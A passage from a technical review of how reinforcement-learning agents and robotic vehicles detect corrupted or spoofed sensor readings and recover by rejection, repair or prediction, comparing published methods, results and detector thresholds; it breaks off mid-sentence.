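$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x^{(i)} - \hat{x}^{(i)}\right|.$$

The rejection threshold is five standard deviations above the average of this score under normal conditions. If normal images averaged 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold would be 0.040. An image below the threshold counts as clean. If an image exceeds it, the controller tries to clean the image using the world model's reconstruction and tests the result. If the cleaned image passes, the agent uses it in ground-truth mode. Otherwise the agent enters predictive mode and acts on the predicted latent state until an image passes again. It then resets its *context*, the memory it carries from step to step, to realign it with the observation. A later section covers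 the problems with re-entry.

Unlike gating, this test ignores the history, because the world model reconstructs the image with its memory set to the starting value. The score therefore measures whether the image resembles the training images, not whether it agrees with the prediction. An image with glare fails the test, but a frozen image or a realistic forgery can pass it.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other rejection tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. One was surprise, which does depend on the prediction. The other was an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise, the random pixel variation that a camera produces in poor light. When Gaussian noise corrupted three-quarters of the images, the agent scored 572 with the classifier and 242 with surprise. When glare corrupted them instead, it scored −578 with the classifier and 100 with surprise.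 The scores varied widely, but the gap under glare is large, so a classifier trained on one kind of fault can fail badly on another.

The main single-sensor test used a four-lane driving task with 192 combinations of corruption type, intensity and share of corrupted images. The rejection method scored highest for every type of corruption shown. Only the alternatives fell to low or negative scores as conditions worsened.

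For all methods, a larger share of corrupted images did more harm than stronger corruption. This makes sense for a controller that rejects bad images, because further damage to an image it already rejects changes nothing, while a larger share of bad images leaves longer gaps between corrections. If the bad images fall at random, usable images are on average four images apart when 75% are bad and eight apart when 87.5% are. Tests of this kind mostly cover short outages, so they show much less about a camera that produces no usable images for a minute.

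Rejection also helped Nvidia's Cosmos Predict 2.5, a very different world model that generates video directly instead of working mainly through a small latent state. Zollicoffer and colleagues gave it a video of a robot arm pouring a liquid, with 75% of the input corrupted, and measured the quality of the continuation on a scale that combines eight scores for sharpness, consistency and smoothness.

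| Corruption | Quality without rejection | Quality with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter in brightness or contrast | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Glare | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Colour fringing | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Partial blockage | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.810 |

Quality ended at about 0.81 regardless of the corruption, so the largest gains came where the unprotected model did worst. The test supports the idea that rejecting bad frames keeps errors out of a video model's predictions, though it covered only one scene. No robot acted on the resulting video, so the test did not measure whether the predictions are good enough to control an arm.

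The method and these results are the same in the December 2025 preprint and the version accepted for the CVPR 2026 Findings track. The accepted version adds an experiment on unfamiliar events, such as an accident or a blocked road, in which the car had to make a prescribed response, such as pulling over. Zollicoffer and colleagues report a failure rate of 100% with no response, 63% with the response alone and 8% with the response plus their rejection method. With the response alone, the unfamiliar images disrupted the latent state that the car needed for the manoeuvre.

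This result supports using predictive mode to complete a short, conservative manoeuvre. However, rejecting an image of an accident carries a risk that rejecting an image distorted by glare does not. The accident image is unfamiliar but accurate, so a controller that rejects it loses information about the obstacle it has to avoid. The prescribed manoeuvre must therefore be safe without that information, or another sensor must supply it.

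### The sensors that still work

Where an agent has several sensors, discarding only the bad ones is usually better than predicting everything. The multi-sensor version of the system searches for the subset of sensors that causes the least surprise:

$$\min_{X' \subseteq X} \; \mathrm{KL}\!\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, X') \;\|\; p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right].$$

Here $X$ is the full set of readings and $X'$ is the part the agent keeps. The distributions $q$ and $p$ are the posterior and prior from the previous section.

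Checking every subset takes too long when there are many sensors, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a shortcut. The controller first measures the surprise of each sensor with all the others blanked out, and ranks them. Starting from the full set, it then blanks one more sensor at a time, most surprising first, measuring the surprise each time. It keeps the latent state with the lowest surprise from either stage. For seven sensors this takes 14 evaluations instead of 128. In the driving tests the shortcut scored about as well as the full search.

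The method was tested in CARLA against an unprotected agent, an agent trained on images with Gaussian noise, and an earlier system that had trained with missing sensors but could not choose which ones to ignore. The three tasks were driving on a four-lane road, turning right and obeying a stop sign. Between zero and five sensors failed, through Gaussian noise, glare, jitter or lag. The unprotected agent's scores often fell to near or below zero as more sensors failed, while those of the agent that selected its sensors declined only mildly in most cases. Under Gaussian noise, the selecting agent roughly matched the agent trained on that noise, although it had not been trained on any itself.

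A second set of tests used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with penalties for unsafe contact. The robots had three overlapping camera views. The selecting agent was again the most robust in reaching goals and pressing buttons, but its ratio of score to safety penalties was only competitive with the alternatives.

At least one sensor stayed clean in every multi-sensor test. This makes the task much easier, especially in CARLA. The simulator's sensors include four bird's-eye views of the road, one of which shows all the traffic information the simulator can draw. If that view stays clean, the agent still has almost everything it needs. On a real car, software has to compute such a view from the cameras and lidar, so glare in the cameras would often spoil it too.

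The search criterion is also biased toward ignoring sensors. In a Kalman filter, surprise is zero when the gain is zero, so minimizing surprise would always mean using no sensors. The learned model partly avoids this because missing input itself increases surprise. It is trained with some sensors blanked, but never all of them at once, so a completely blank input is still outside its training.

Even so, a subset can have low surprise simply because it contains nothing new. Suppose one camera has frozen on an image of an empty road when a pedestrian steps out. The working sensors detect the pedestrian, which the model did not predict, while the frozen image still matches the prediction. The search could then keep the frozen camera and discard the working sensors. An engineer can reduce this danger with an optional setting that prevents the search from dropping certain sensors, such as a short-range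 obstacle detector.

The same search can select among different versions of one sensor's data. In the survival game Crafter, Zollicoffer and colleagues gave an agent six views of the same scene, including a greyscale image and a map of nearby dangers. When they turned all the grass yellow, blanking the most surprising views seemed to help. When they disguised enemies, which affected many views at once, using only the least surprising view seemed to work better. They treat these results as preliminary. Because all six views come from the same source, they offer no protection if that source fails.

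### Repairing the observation

A noisy or incomplete reading still contains information about the present, and replacing it entirely with a prediction discards that information. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) adds a repair stage to a policy without retraining it. The observations are lists of 11 to 376 numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. A detector network has learned to reproduce normal sequences of these lists. If any number differs too much from its reproduction, a second network, the *denoiser*, supplies a corrected observation to the policy.

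Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on examples of attacked observations. They made these by applying two kinds of attack to recordings of normal operation, so they could produce training data without making a robot fall. They tested the system on five simulated robots under four kinds of attack. Under attack, one policy for a hopping robot earned a reward of 390 without the defence and 2,219 with it. With the defence on and no attack, it earned 3,506. In the worst case for a four-legged robot, the defended policy earned 1,042 under attack, compared with 5,538 when there was no attack.

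With no attack, the policies kept 91% to 100% of their original reward. The denoiser did little harm because it acted only after an alarm, and the detectors were right at least 95% of the time on normal data. Retraining a policy under attack, the main alternative, gave lower rewards in normal operation. Under attack, the two approaches were about equal. The repair stage had the higher average reward in six of ten comparisons and the higher reward under the most damaging attack in five.

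#### Repair with a diffusion model

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, repair every observation instead of waiting for an alarm. Their tool is a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps and is best known for generating images. During training, a computer mixes a true state $s$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to estimate that noise. The repaired state $\hat{s}$ follows by rearranging the formula:

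$$\tilde{s} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{\tilde{s} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}.$$

$\bar\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original state remains. The network estimates the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, from the noisy state $\tilde{s}$, the last action and the states it has already repaired. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.64, a true value of 10 with noise of 2 becomes 9.2. A correct noise estimate restores 10, while an estimate of 1 gives 10.75. In operation, the controller starts from the actual reading, removes noise over up to ten steps, and averages 50 of these repairs. Because it starts from the reading, an unexpected change in the surroundings can still affect what the policy receives.

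Each repair depends on earlier repairs, so errors can build up much as drift does. Ordinary training hides this problem because the network always receives true past states. Yang and Xu instead train over several consecutive steps and feed the network its own repaired states as history. For the simulated hopping robot, errors built up severely after ordinary training. Training over six steps largely prevented this, and longer sequences brought almost no further improvement.

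The next table shows some of their results for one learned policy, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Mixed" training data come from a policy that was still learning, and "expert" data from one that had finished training. For the third row, the experimenters drew 20 random disturbances at each step and used the one that changed the policy's action most.

| Robot and training data | Disturbance | Undisturbed score | Disturbed, no repair | Disturbed, with repair |
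|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | Random noise, 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | Random noise, 0.10 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 |
| Hopper, mixed | Worst of 20, up to 0.10 | 95.7 | 9.9 | 38.3 |

Repair helped in every row of the table, but it recovered most of the loss only in the first. It did not help one walking robot whose policy had already been trained to resist disturbances. That robot scored about 89 with or without repair.

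The same model can fill in missing values while keeping the measured ones, repeatedly blending the two so that they fit together. When one to five of 11 or 17 values were missing, policies trained on mixed data lost little performance.

All of this depends on a correct starting point. Yang and Xu assume in their derivation that the first state is known exactly, and in the tests with missing values, nothing was missing until the second step. If a robot switched on with a faulty position sensor, the model would base its first repairs on a false history.

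Diffusion repair also takes time. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes another diffusion method that brought attacked inputs closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths tested, but its running time grew with the number of diffusion steps. A controller must finish the repair before the next action is due, so extra steps are useful only if the computer is fast enough.

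#### Constant offsets

Suppose someone knocks the corridor robot's camera, and every image now places the robot 10 centimetres too far to the left. The readings contain no extra noise and change from step to step exactly as they should, so a model trained to remove random noise has little evidence of the error. Industrial robots can have the same problem when a joint's calibration changes from day to day.

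*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a constant offset cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. If $o_t = s_t + b$, where $s_t$ is the true state and $b$ is the offset, then $o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$. These differences can narrow down the position. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. A diffusion model generates a set of candidate positions from recent movements and actions.

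A separate forecasting model uses offsets recorded earlier to predict several possible values for today's offset. The system subtracts each value from the reading to get a second set of positions, the forecast positions. For each coordinate, it selects the forecast position closest to any candidate. If the forecast positions are 6.9, 7.6 and 8.2 metres and the candidates are 3.0 and 7.5 metres, it selects 7.6. Until enough movements have accumulated in each run, it relies on the forecast alone.

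Ada and colleagues added DMBP to the forecasts to test whether noise repair could serve the same purpose. The average scores for three of their six comparisons are below.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast and DMBP | Forecast and candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Kitchen tasks | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

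DMBP lowered the average score in four of the six comparisons, while the candidate method raised it in all six. The gain was small in the kitchen, perhaps because it has no maze walls to narrow down the position. Without a record of earlier offsets, the candidates alone improved the score by about 150% over no correction. The complete system, which uses that record, scored nearly twice as high as the candidates alone.

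The method handles only errors that add a fixed amount to a reading, although it also worked when that amount changed every 50 steps. A camera that has turned on its mount, or a wheel sensor that reads 5% too high, produces an error that depends on the state. Recalibration or a second sensor is more reliable for such errors.

### Training with missing input

Most of these substitutes work better if the agent was trained with some of its input missing. A network trained only with six working sensors treats the zeros from a disconnected camera as an image of total darkness, and may respond with an extreme action.

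*Observational dropout* hides the whole observation at random time steps during training. Freeman, Metz and Ha used it to train a pole-balancing agent. They did not directly reward accurate prediction. The internal model became useful only because the policy had to act on its output when the observation was hidden.

*Sensor masking* hides some of the sensors from the model during training. At each time step, Zollicoffer and colleagues' version picks a number from zero to one less than the number of sensors, then blanks that many at random. With six sensors, two or three are missing on average. The model learns to infer the latent state from whichever sensors remain instead of depending on any single one.

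A comparison of training with and without masking on six driving and robot tasks found that masked agents learned more slowly at first but finished with similar or slightly higher scores and less variation. Masking therefore seems to do little harm in normal operation. The comparison doesn't show how much masking helps when sensors fail, though the CARLA results give some indication. The earlier system that trained with missing sensors but could not select among them remained sensitive to glare and lag. Masking prepares an agent for an absent sensor, but a false reading still does harm until something identifies and removes it.

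How long each mask lasts also matters. Each of the six sensors is missing about 42% of the time, but because the computer draws a new mask at every time step, the chance that a given sensor is missing for any particular ten steps in a row is about one in 6,000. Real faults last longer, since a loose cable or a dirty lens affects every reading until someone fixes it. An engineer who expects such faults should keep some masks in place for as long as the outages the robot has to handle.

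## Replacing single sensors on drones and rovers

A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is rotating and outputs only three numbers at a time. A few equations can predict those numbers, so a drone can replace a gyroscope without a large world model. Choi and colleagues used this principle to build *software sensors*, programs that predict what a physical sensor should read and can replace it while the other sensors keep working. The vehicles use a PID controller instead of a neural network to choose their actions. The controller calculates a correction from the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing.

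### Building the software sensors

The method starts with a model of the vehicle, which in discrete time is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D u_t.$$

The state $x_t$ of a quadrotor contains twelve numbers: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The input $u_t$ is the autopilot's target, and $y_t$ is the predicted output. Because the input is a target rather than a motor command, the model covers the controller as well as the vehicle.

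Choi and colleagues fix the form of the equations in advance for each type of vehicle. An optimisation program finds the values of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ that best reproduce the vehicle's flight logs. Since only these values are unknown, the method needs much less data than a neural network. The logs come from randomly generated missions with varied manoeuvres. The logs can hold as few as ten entries per second, while the most important sensors deliver 400 readings per second, so the researchers interpolate the data to a common rate.

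The next step converts the predicted state into sensor readings.

| Physical sensor | Source of the software reading |
|---|---|
| GPS | Predicted position and velocity |
| Gyroscope | Predicted rotation rate |
| Accelerometer | Change in predicted velocity over several time steps |
| Barometer | Predicted altitude, converted to air pressure |
| Magnetometer | Predicted heading, used directly in place of a magnetic field reading |

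In the barometer formula, pressure falls exponentially with height. Near sea level at 15 °C, a climb of 10 metres lowers the expected reading by about 120 pascals, or 0.12%. The software smooths the physical readings before comparing them with the predictions, because the raw accelerometer signal fluctuates enough to cause false alarms.

### Corrections and the switch

The predictions drift, so the software regularly resets them to the physical readings. On the 3DR Solo, a commercial quadrotor, it does this every 575 milliseconds, or 230 cycles of the control loop. A longer interval would let more drift build up and cause false alarms, while a much shorter one might reset the predictions before an attack could produce a noticeable error. Choi and colleagues set the interval to the largest time lag they found between the predicted and measured signals in normal operation.

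Wind needs a separate correction because it pushes the vehicle off the prediction again in every window. The software averages the prediction error over one window and subtracts that average from the predictions in the next. If a headwind makes the software accelerometer read 0.5 m/s² too high, the software subtracts 0.5 m/s² from that accelerometer's readings in the next window. This works as long as the wind changes little in half a second. During an attack, the software has no trustworthy readings with which to update the correction, so the correction keeps its last value even if the wind changes.

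To decide when to switch, the software adds up the differences between the physical reading $m_t$ and the software reading $\hat m_t$:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + |m_t - \hat m_t|.$$

This sum, the accumulated residual, resets to zero at the start of each window. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the controller receives the software reading instead of the physical one. The threshold is the largest residual recorded in any window of normal operation, plus a margin. One threshold in the experiments was 38. A constant difference of 1 per cycle would exceed it after 39 cycles, about a tenth of a second. A constant difference of 0.1 would reach only 23 before the sum was reset.

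The controller returns to the physical sensor after the residual has stayed below a second, usually lower, threshold for a set number of cycles. But in the published pseudocode, the residual never resets during recovery and can only grow, so anyone who implements the algorithm has to add a reset.

### How long the replacement worked

Choi and colleagues tested four simulated vehicles and two real ones, the 3DR Solo and a small rover. As in their crash experiment, they falsified the readings in software, not with sound or radio signals. With the chosen window and threshold, there were no false alarms in 20 missions without an attack and no missed attacks in 20 missions with one.

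They then measured how long a simulated drone stayed within three metres of its expected position after the switch. In light and moderate wind, up to 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), it stayed within that distance for at least 10 seconds. Above 20 miles per hour, the time was much shorter. Above 27 miles per hour, the wind alone pushed the residual over the threshold, so the software would have replaced a working sensor. Such drones are not supposed to fly in winds above 22 miles per hour.

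Recovery also depended on which sensors were attacked. The 3DR Solo recovered when the attack falsified its GPS and both barometers, or one or two of its three gyroscopes. When it falsified all three gyroscopes, recovery lasted only about 3 seconds. Small errors in the predicted rotation rate added up to a growing error in the drone's angle, and the drone began to swing from side to side.

Other sensors can slow this down. The accelerometer indicates which way is down and the magnetometer indicates the heading, so they give a rough estimate of the drone's orientation. Combining that estimate with the software gyroscope made the flight steadier and the recovery longer. The combined estimate is no longer pure prediction, and it fails if the attack also reaches the accelerometer or the magnetometer.

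In one outdoor test, the 3DR Solo kept hovering, with some oscillation, while all three gyroscopes gave false readings. In another, it flew a square course with only a small deviation even though its GPS position was 20 metres off.

Choi and colleagues use software sensors to prevent an immediate crash and give the vehicle time for an emergency action, such as landing or handing control to a person. They do not claim that software sensors can replace physical ones for a whole mission. They consider 10 seconds enough because drivers in studies of automated cars took about 3 to 7 seconds to resume control. A remote pilot who is not watching the drone may need longer.

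### A small error that went unnoticed

One test on the real rover exposed a weakness in the regular resets. The rover was supposed to drive straight, turn sharply left and drive straight again. During the first stretch, the attacker shifted the rover's GPS longitude by about 0.00001 degrees, at most 1.1 metres on the ground. The controller tried to correct the apparent error, which gradually moved the rover to the right.

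The attacker predicted the rover's straight path well enough to keep the residual below the threshold. At each reset, the software copied the false position into its model, so the prediction moved away from the true position along with the GPS reading. But the attacker did not know the rover would turn. When it did, the false positions no longer matched its motion, and the software sensor took over. This stopped the drift to the right but could not undo the existing deviation, because the model had no record of the true position.

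The rover would have needed an independent position measurement to get back on course. Choi and colleagues suggest obtaining one from the surroundings or nearby vehicles. They also suggest occasional secret manoeuvres, which would make such an attack harder to sustain.

### The overcompensation objection

Choi and colleagues leave the vehicle's normal controller in place and correct only its input, which Lu and colleagues call *shallow recovery*. In *deep recovery*, the vehicle switches to a controller designed to bring it back to a safe state. Lu and colleagues' intuition is that deep recovery is sounder because it aims at a defined safe state, but they say the field still needs an agreed way to measure this.

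*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) raises a more specific objection to shallow recovery. PID controllers handle brief disturbances well, but they can overcompensate for a persistent false reading because they respond partly to the sum of past errors, which keeps growing. An error of 0.2 metres that lasts ten seconds adds as much to that sum as an error of 2 metres that lasts one second. A predicted state is never exactly right, so the controller may overcompensate for the prediction's errors too.

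Dash and colleagues first showed the effect by flying a real drone in a straight line and falsifying its GPS readings for three to five seconds at a time. The position error stayed within 0.2 metres, but the roll angle, which should have stayed near zero, swung between −10 and 20 degrees.

They then trained two neural networks of the same type to test substitution. One predicted the drone's state and passed it to the PID controller. The other was a *feed-forward* controller, which predicted the control command and bypassed the PID controller. The table shows how far, on average, each method's commanded roll angle was from the angle in a flight without an attack.

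| Method under attack | Error with all inputs | Error with selected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller alone | 8.09° | – |
| Predicted state passed to the PID controller | 6.16° | 3.91° |
| Command predicted directly | 5.85° | 0.86° |

With all inputs, bypassing the PID controller reduced the error only slightly. The large difference appeared after Dash and colleagues removed closely correlated inputs that amplify small disturbances, such as raw GPS and accelerometer values. The results support the objection, but overcompensation may explain only part of the difference because the two networks also had different inputs. The test used only one drone.

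The finished system, PID-Piper, runs the feed-forward network alongside the PID controller. If their commands keep differing, the network takes over until the commands match again. The network still uses position and orientation estimates that depend on the sensors, but it has learned to give little weight to sudden changes in them.

### The comparison behind the 83% figure

Dash and colleagues compared PID-Piper with software sensors, testing each on 30 simulated missions that lasted about three minutes on average. The attacks produced large errors in the gyroscope or GPS readings, sometimes during vulnerable moments such as landing. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

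| Outcome | Software sensors | PID-Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Mission successful | 4 (13%) | 25 (83%) |
| Missed the destination without crashing or stalling | 15 (50%) | 5 (17%) |
| Crashed or stalled | 11 (37%) | 0 |

The paper's text gives the crash rate as 35%, but 11 out of 30 is 37%, which is also the figure in *Detection is not enough*, a slide presentation by Dash, Chen and colleagues.

The test measured whether vehicles completed their missions, but Choi and colleagues never claimed they would. A vehicle that missed its destination may still have had time for an emergency landing. The 11 crashes and stalls are more serious, but Dash and colleagues do not report how long after the attack they happened. A crash after two seconds would contradict Choi and colleagues' claim, but one after 15 seconds would not.

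The original code for the software sensors was not public, so Dash and colleagues built their own version for the comparison and fitted it to their own data. Without any attack, this version switched on in 6 of 30 missions, and 3 of those missions failed. PID-Piper switched on unnecessarily in 3 of 30 missions and completed all three. Choi and colleagues had reported no false alarms in their own test of the software sensors. The reconstruction may have been less well tuned than the original, or the missions may have been harder.

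On three real vehicles, PID-Piper completed about 87% of missions under attack. Those missions covered only 50 metres, so a landing 10 metres off target still counted as a success. *Feed-Forward Controller-Based Recovery for Robotic Vehicles from Physical Attacks*, a longer version of the paper by Dash, Li and colleagues, reports an 86% completion rate across six vehicles, three of them real.

### Replacing only the false sensors

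A recovery system that discards every sensor after an alarm also loses the accurate readings. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, demonstrated this problem on a real drone. They falsified its GPS and accelerometer during take-off, and the recovery system discarded all five types of sensor. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres but rose to 18, because the system's estimate of its height stayed below 10 for too long. After a second attack during landing, it touched down 15 metres from its destination.

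Their alternative, DeLorean, identifies the false sensors and replaces only those. This is difficult because the autopilot combines its sensors in a Kalman filter, so a single false sensor can disturb several estimates. DeLorean waits for a separate detector to raise an alarm, then checks 18 quantities, such as position along each axis and rotation rate about each axis. For each quantity $s$, it calculates two recent changes:

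$$e_1 = |s_t - s_{t-1}|, \qquad e_2 = |s_{t-2} - s_{t-3}|.$$

If both changes exceed a limit $\delta$, DeLorean marks the sensor that supplies that quantity as false. The limit is three standard deviations above the median change in flights without an attack. Dash and colleagues describe the calculation as a *factor graph*, which breaks a large probability calculation into small functions. Their functions can only equal 0 or 1, so the calculation reduces to the rule above.

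For one horizontal axis of the test drone, the limit was 3.4 metres. If four successive positions were 0, 20, 5 and 30 metres, the change from the first to the second would be 20 metres and from the third to the fourth 25 metres. Both are above the limit, so DeLorean would mark the GPS as false. If the positions were 0, 20, 20 and 20 metres, the second of these changes would be zero, and the rule as published would miss the error. A spoofed signal can jump once and then stay wrong by a constant amount like this, but the experiments used false readings whose error varied.

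In 100 simulated missions with up to four types of sensor under attack, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors 95% of the time on average. Three methods that compared each sensor's reading with a prediction did so 56% to 63% of the time. The separate check also reduced false alarms. In 20 flights with wind but no attack, DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in 5% of cases, compared with 15% to 20% for the other methods.

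#### Starting from an uncorrupted state

Lu and colleagues point out that recovery also requires knowing when the attack began. A prediction that starts from a state the attacker has already corrupted carries the error forward, as the rover's did. DeLorean therefore records its states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and starts from the one before.

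The window must be at least as long as the time a subtle attack can go undetected. In tests on these vehicles, the detector took up to about 18 seconds to flag a slow GPS attack. A long window makes an uncorrupted starting point more likely, but the model must then predict further forward to reach the present. DeLorean replaces the false sensors' readings with this prediction and uses current readings from the other sensors. A dedicated recovery controller then chooses actions that keep the distance from the target and the control effort small, so DeLorean is a form of deep recovery.

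The protection is incomplete. In one simulated test, a gradually increasing attack moved a drone 3.28 metres off its path and corrupted the stored window before the detector flagged it. DeLorean still held the drone at its planned altitude of 20 metres, but this does not show that the controller had an accurate estimate of the drone's horizontal position.

#### Results with several false sensors

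Dash and colleagues compared four recovery methods on simulated vehicles, running 100 missions per vehicle with each method. An attack on one type of sensor falsified the readings of every sensor of that type. The table shows the percentage of missions that succeeded, by the same 10-metre standard as before.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Replacing every sensor | DeLorean |
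|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

With one type of sensor under attack, software sensors succeeded in 64% of missions, compared with 13% when the PID-Piper paper tested them. Mostly the same researchers ran both tests, so the success rate evidently depends heavily on the implementation and the attacks. PID-Piper did better than software sensors in both tests, which makes its lead more credible than the exact size of the gap.

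DeLorean's advantage over replacing every sensor was largest when most sensors still worked. With one sensor type under attack, recovery made missions 2.4% longer with DeLorean and 14.5% longer when every sensor was replaced. When all five types were under attack, the two methods performed identically because DeLorean had no working sensors left.

On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed every mission when up to three types of sensor were under attack, and 80% of missions when all five were. None of these vehicles crashed, but in simulation, 4% of missions with four or five types under attack ended in a crash.

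The 80% figure seems hard to reconcile with the 3 seconds that Choi and colleagues' drone managed without working gyroscopes. One difference is the dedicated recovery controller. Another is that each attack had a range of 200 metres, so a moving vehicle could leave the affected area and use its sensors again. The slides by Dash and colleagues accordingly describe DeLorean as a defence against localised attacks and PID-Piper as one against persistent attacks on a single sensor. The DeLorean experiments also assumed that the vehicle started outside the attacked area and had a clear path.

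### Learned predictors and learned controllers

Software sensors need equations of a known form, and DeLorean needs a physical model of the vehicle. In *Recovery-by-Learning*, Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues (2021) instead use a neural network that learns how different sensors' readings relate over time. After an alarm, the network estimates the vehicle's state from stored data that the system considers uncorrupted. They tested the method on recorded data and in a ground-vehicle simulator. Lu and colleagues caution that such networks need a lot of training data and may fit it too closely, which would make them unreliable in unfamiliar manoeuvres.

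A 2025 tutorial by Dash and Pattabiraman still gives a central place to two older methods, software sensors and feed-forward control, for recovering vehicles with PID controllers. It presents a separate type of recovery for vehicles with learned controllers. An engineer who wants to use software sensors with a neural-network policy has to test that combination, because the durations and success rates for software sensors and PID-Piper come from vehicles that normally fly or drive with PID controllers.

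## Deciding when to reject an observation

A controller can replace a false reading only after a detector has flagged it. The detector scores each observation and compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is too high, false readings reach the policy. If it is too low, the controller rejects accurate readings and acts on predictions instead, often just when something unexpected has happened.

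### Five scores and what they miss

The simplest score is the *single-step residual*, the size of the innovation divided by its usual spread. A chi-square gate uses the squared residual. The residual reveals a sudden error, such as the 44-centimetre innovation in the corridor, but can miss an error that grows by two centimetres per step.

A residual can also shrink when something breaks. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan with a fixed world model while a fault distorts their commands. If a weak motor moves an arm less far than commanded, the model has less motion to predict, so its total error can fall.

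*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up small residuals over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h.$$

Here $z_t$ is the residual's distance above its normal average, in standard deviations. Subtracting the slack $k$ at every step keeps ordinary variation from adding up. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$. With these values, a fault that raises the residual by one standard deviation adds 0.5 per step on average and triggers the alarm after about 17 steps. A test that flags single readings above three standard deviations would flag only about 2% of these readings. But CUSUM misses a single reading that is six standard deviations too high, because it adds only 5.5 to the sum.

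Yang ran the test on a simulated walking robot whose world model was still learning. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled. At 20 frames a second that would be 10 to 50 seconds, soon enough to start retraining but far too late to keep a bad image from reaching the policy. The detector compares each value with a sliding average of recent ones so that gradual learning does not cause alarms, but this means it would also miss a sensor error that grows slowly.

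*Reconstruction error*, the score in the single-camera CARLA system, is an average over all pixels, so errors in a small part of the image barely change it. Suppose a false obstacle covers 1% of the image and the reproduction is wrong by 0.5 at each of those pixels. The average rises by only 0.005, whereas the threshold in the earlier example was 0.020 above the normal average.

*Surprise*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a world model's posterior $q$ and its prior $p$, measures how far an observation shifts the model's belief about the latent state:

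$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Suppose the latent state records only whether a doorway ahead is clear or occupied, and the prior is 99% clear and 1% occupied. An image that changes this to 10% clear and 90% occupied has a surprise of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.99)$, or 3.8. An image that raises the probability of a clear doorway to 99.9% has a surprise of 0.007. The formula doesn't account for why the belief changed, so a person in the doorway and a patch of glare that the encoder mistakes for a person can both score 3.8.

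The Atari defence uses a score called *action disagreement*, which does not detect an error that leaves the current action unchanged. That error may still enter the agent's memory and cause a mistake at the next turning. The score is also high whenever an accurate image calls for an unexpected action, such as stopping for a person.

| Score | Compares | Corruption it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step residual | A reading with its prediction | Slowly growing errors |
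| CUSUM | Residuals with their normal level over many steps | Brief errors, and lasting ones smaller than the slack |
| Reconstruction error | An image with the model's reproduction of it | Frozen images, realistic forgeries and small false objects |
| Surprise | Beliefs with and without the observation | False readings that match the prediction, and errors in anything the latent state omits |
| Action disagreement | Actions chosen from the reading and from the prediction | Errors that matter only later |

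### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is corrupted, and a detector catches 99% of corrupted frames and wrongly rejects 0.1% of good ones. In a million frames, it rejects 99 of the 100 corrupted frames and about 1,000 of the 999,900 good ones, so only one rejection in eleven is correct. At 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, the controller discards about 72 good frames and seven bad ones every hour. For half the rejections to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the rate of corruption.

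The least accurate detector that Xiong and colleagues tested was right on 95% of normal observations, which at 20 observations a second would mean up to 3,600 false alarms an hour. These false alarms do little harm in their system because each one only replaces a good observation with a repaired version close to it. In a system that switches to pure prediction, each false alarm discards an observation that would have corrected the model's drift.

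Requiring several alarms in a row probably helps less than it would if false alarms were independent. Frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause the next two. With independent false alarms, three in a row would occur only once in a billion frames. An engineer should therefore measure the false alarm rate on continuous recordings and count how often and for how long the controller would have entered predictive mode.

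### What five standard deviations guarantee

Zollicoffer and colleagues set the threshold of their single-camera system five standard deviations above the average reconstruction error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 3 good frames in 10 million exceed this threshold, or about one false rejection every two days at 20 frames a second.

Reconstruction errors need not follow a normal distribution. For any distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality gives

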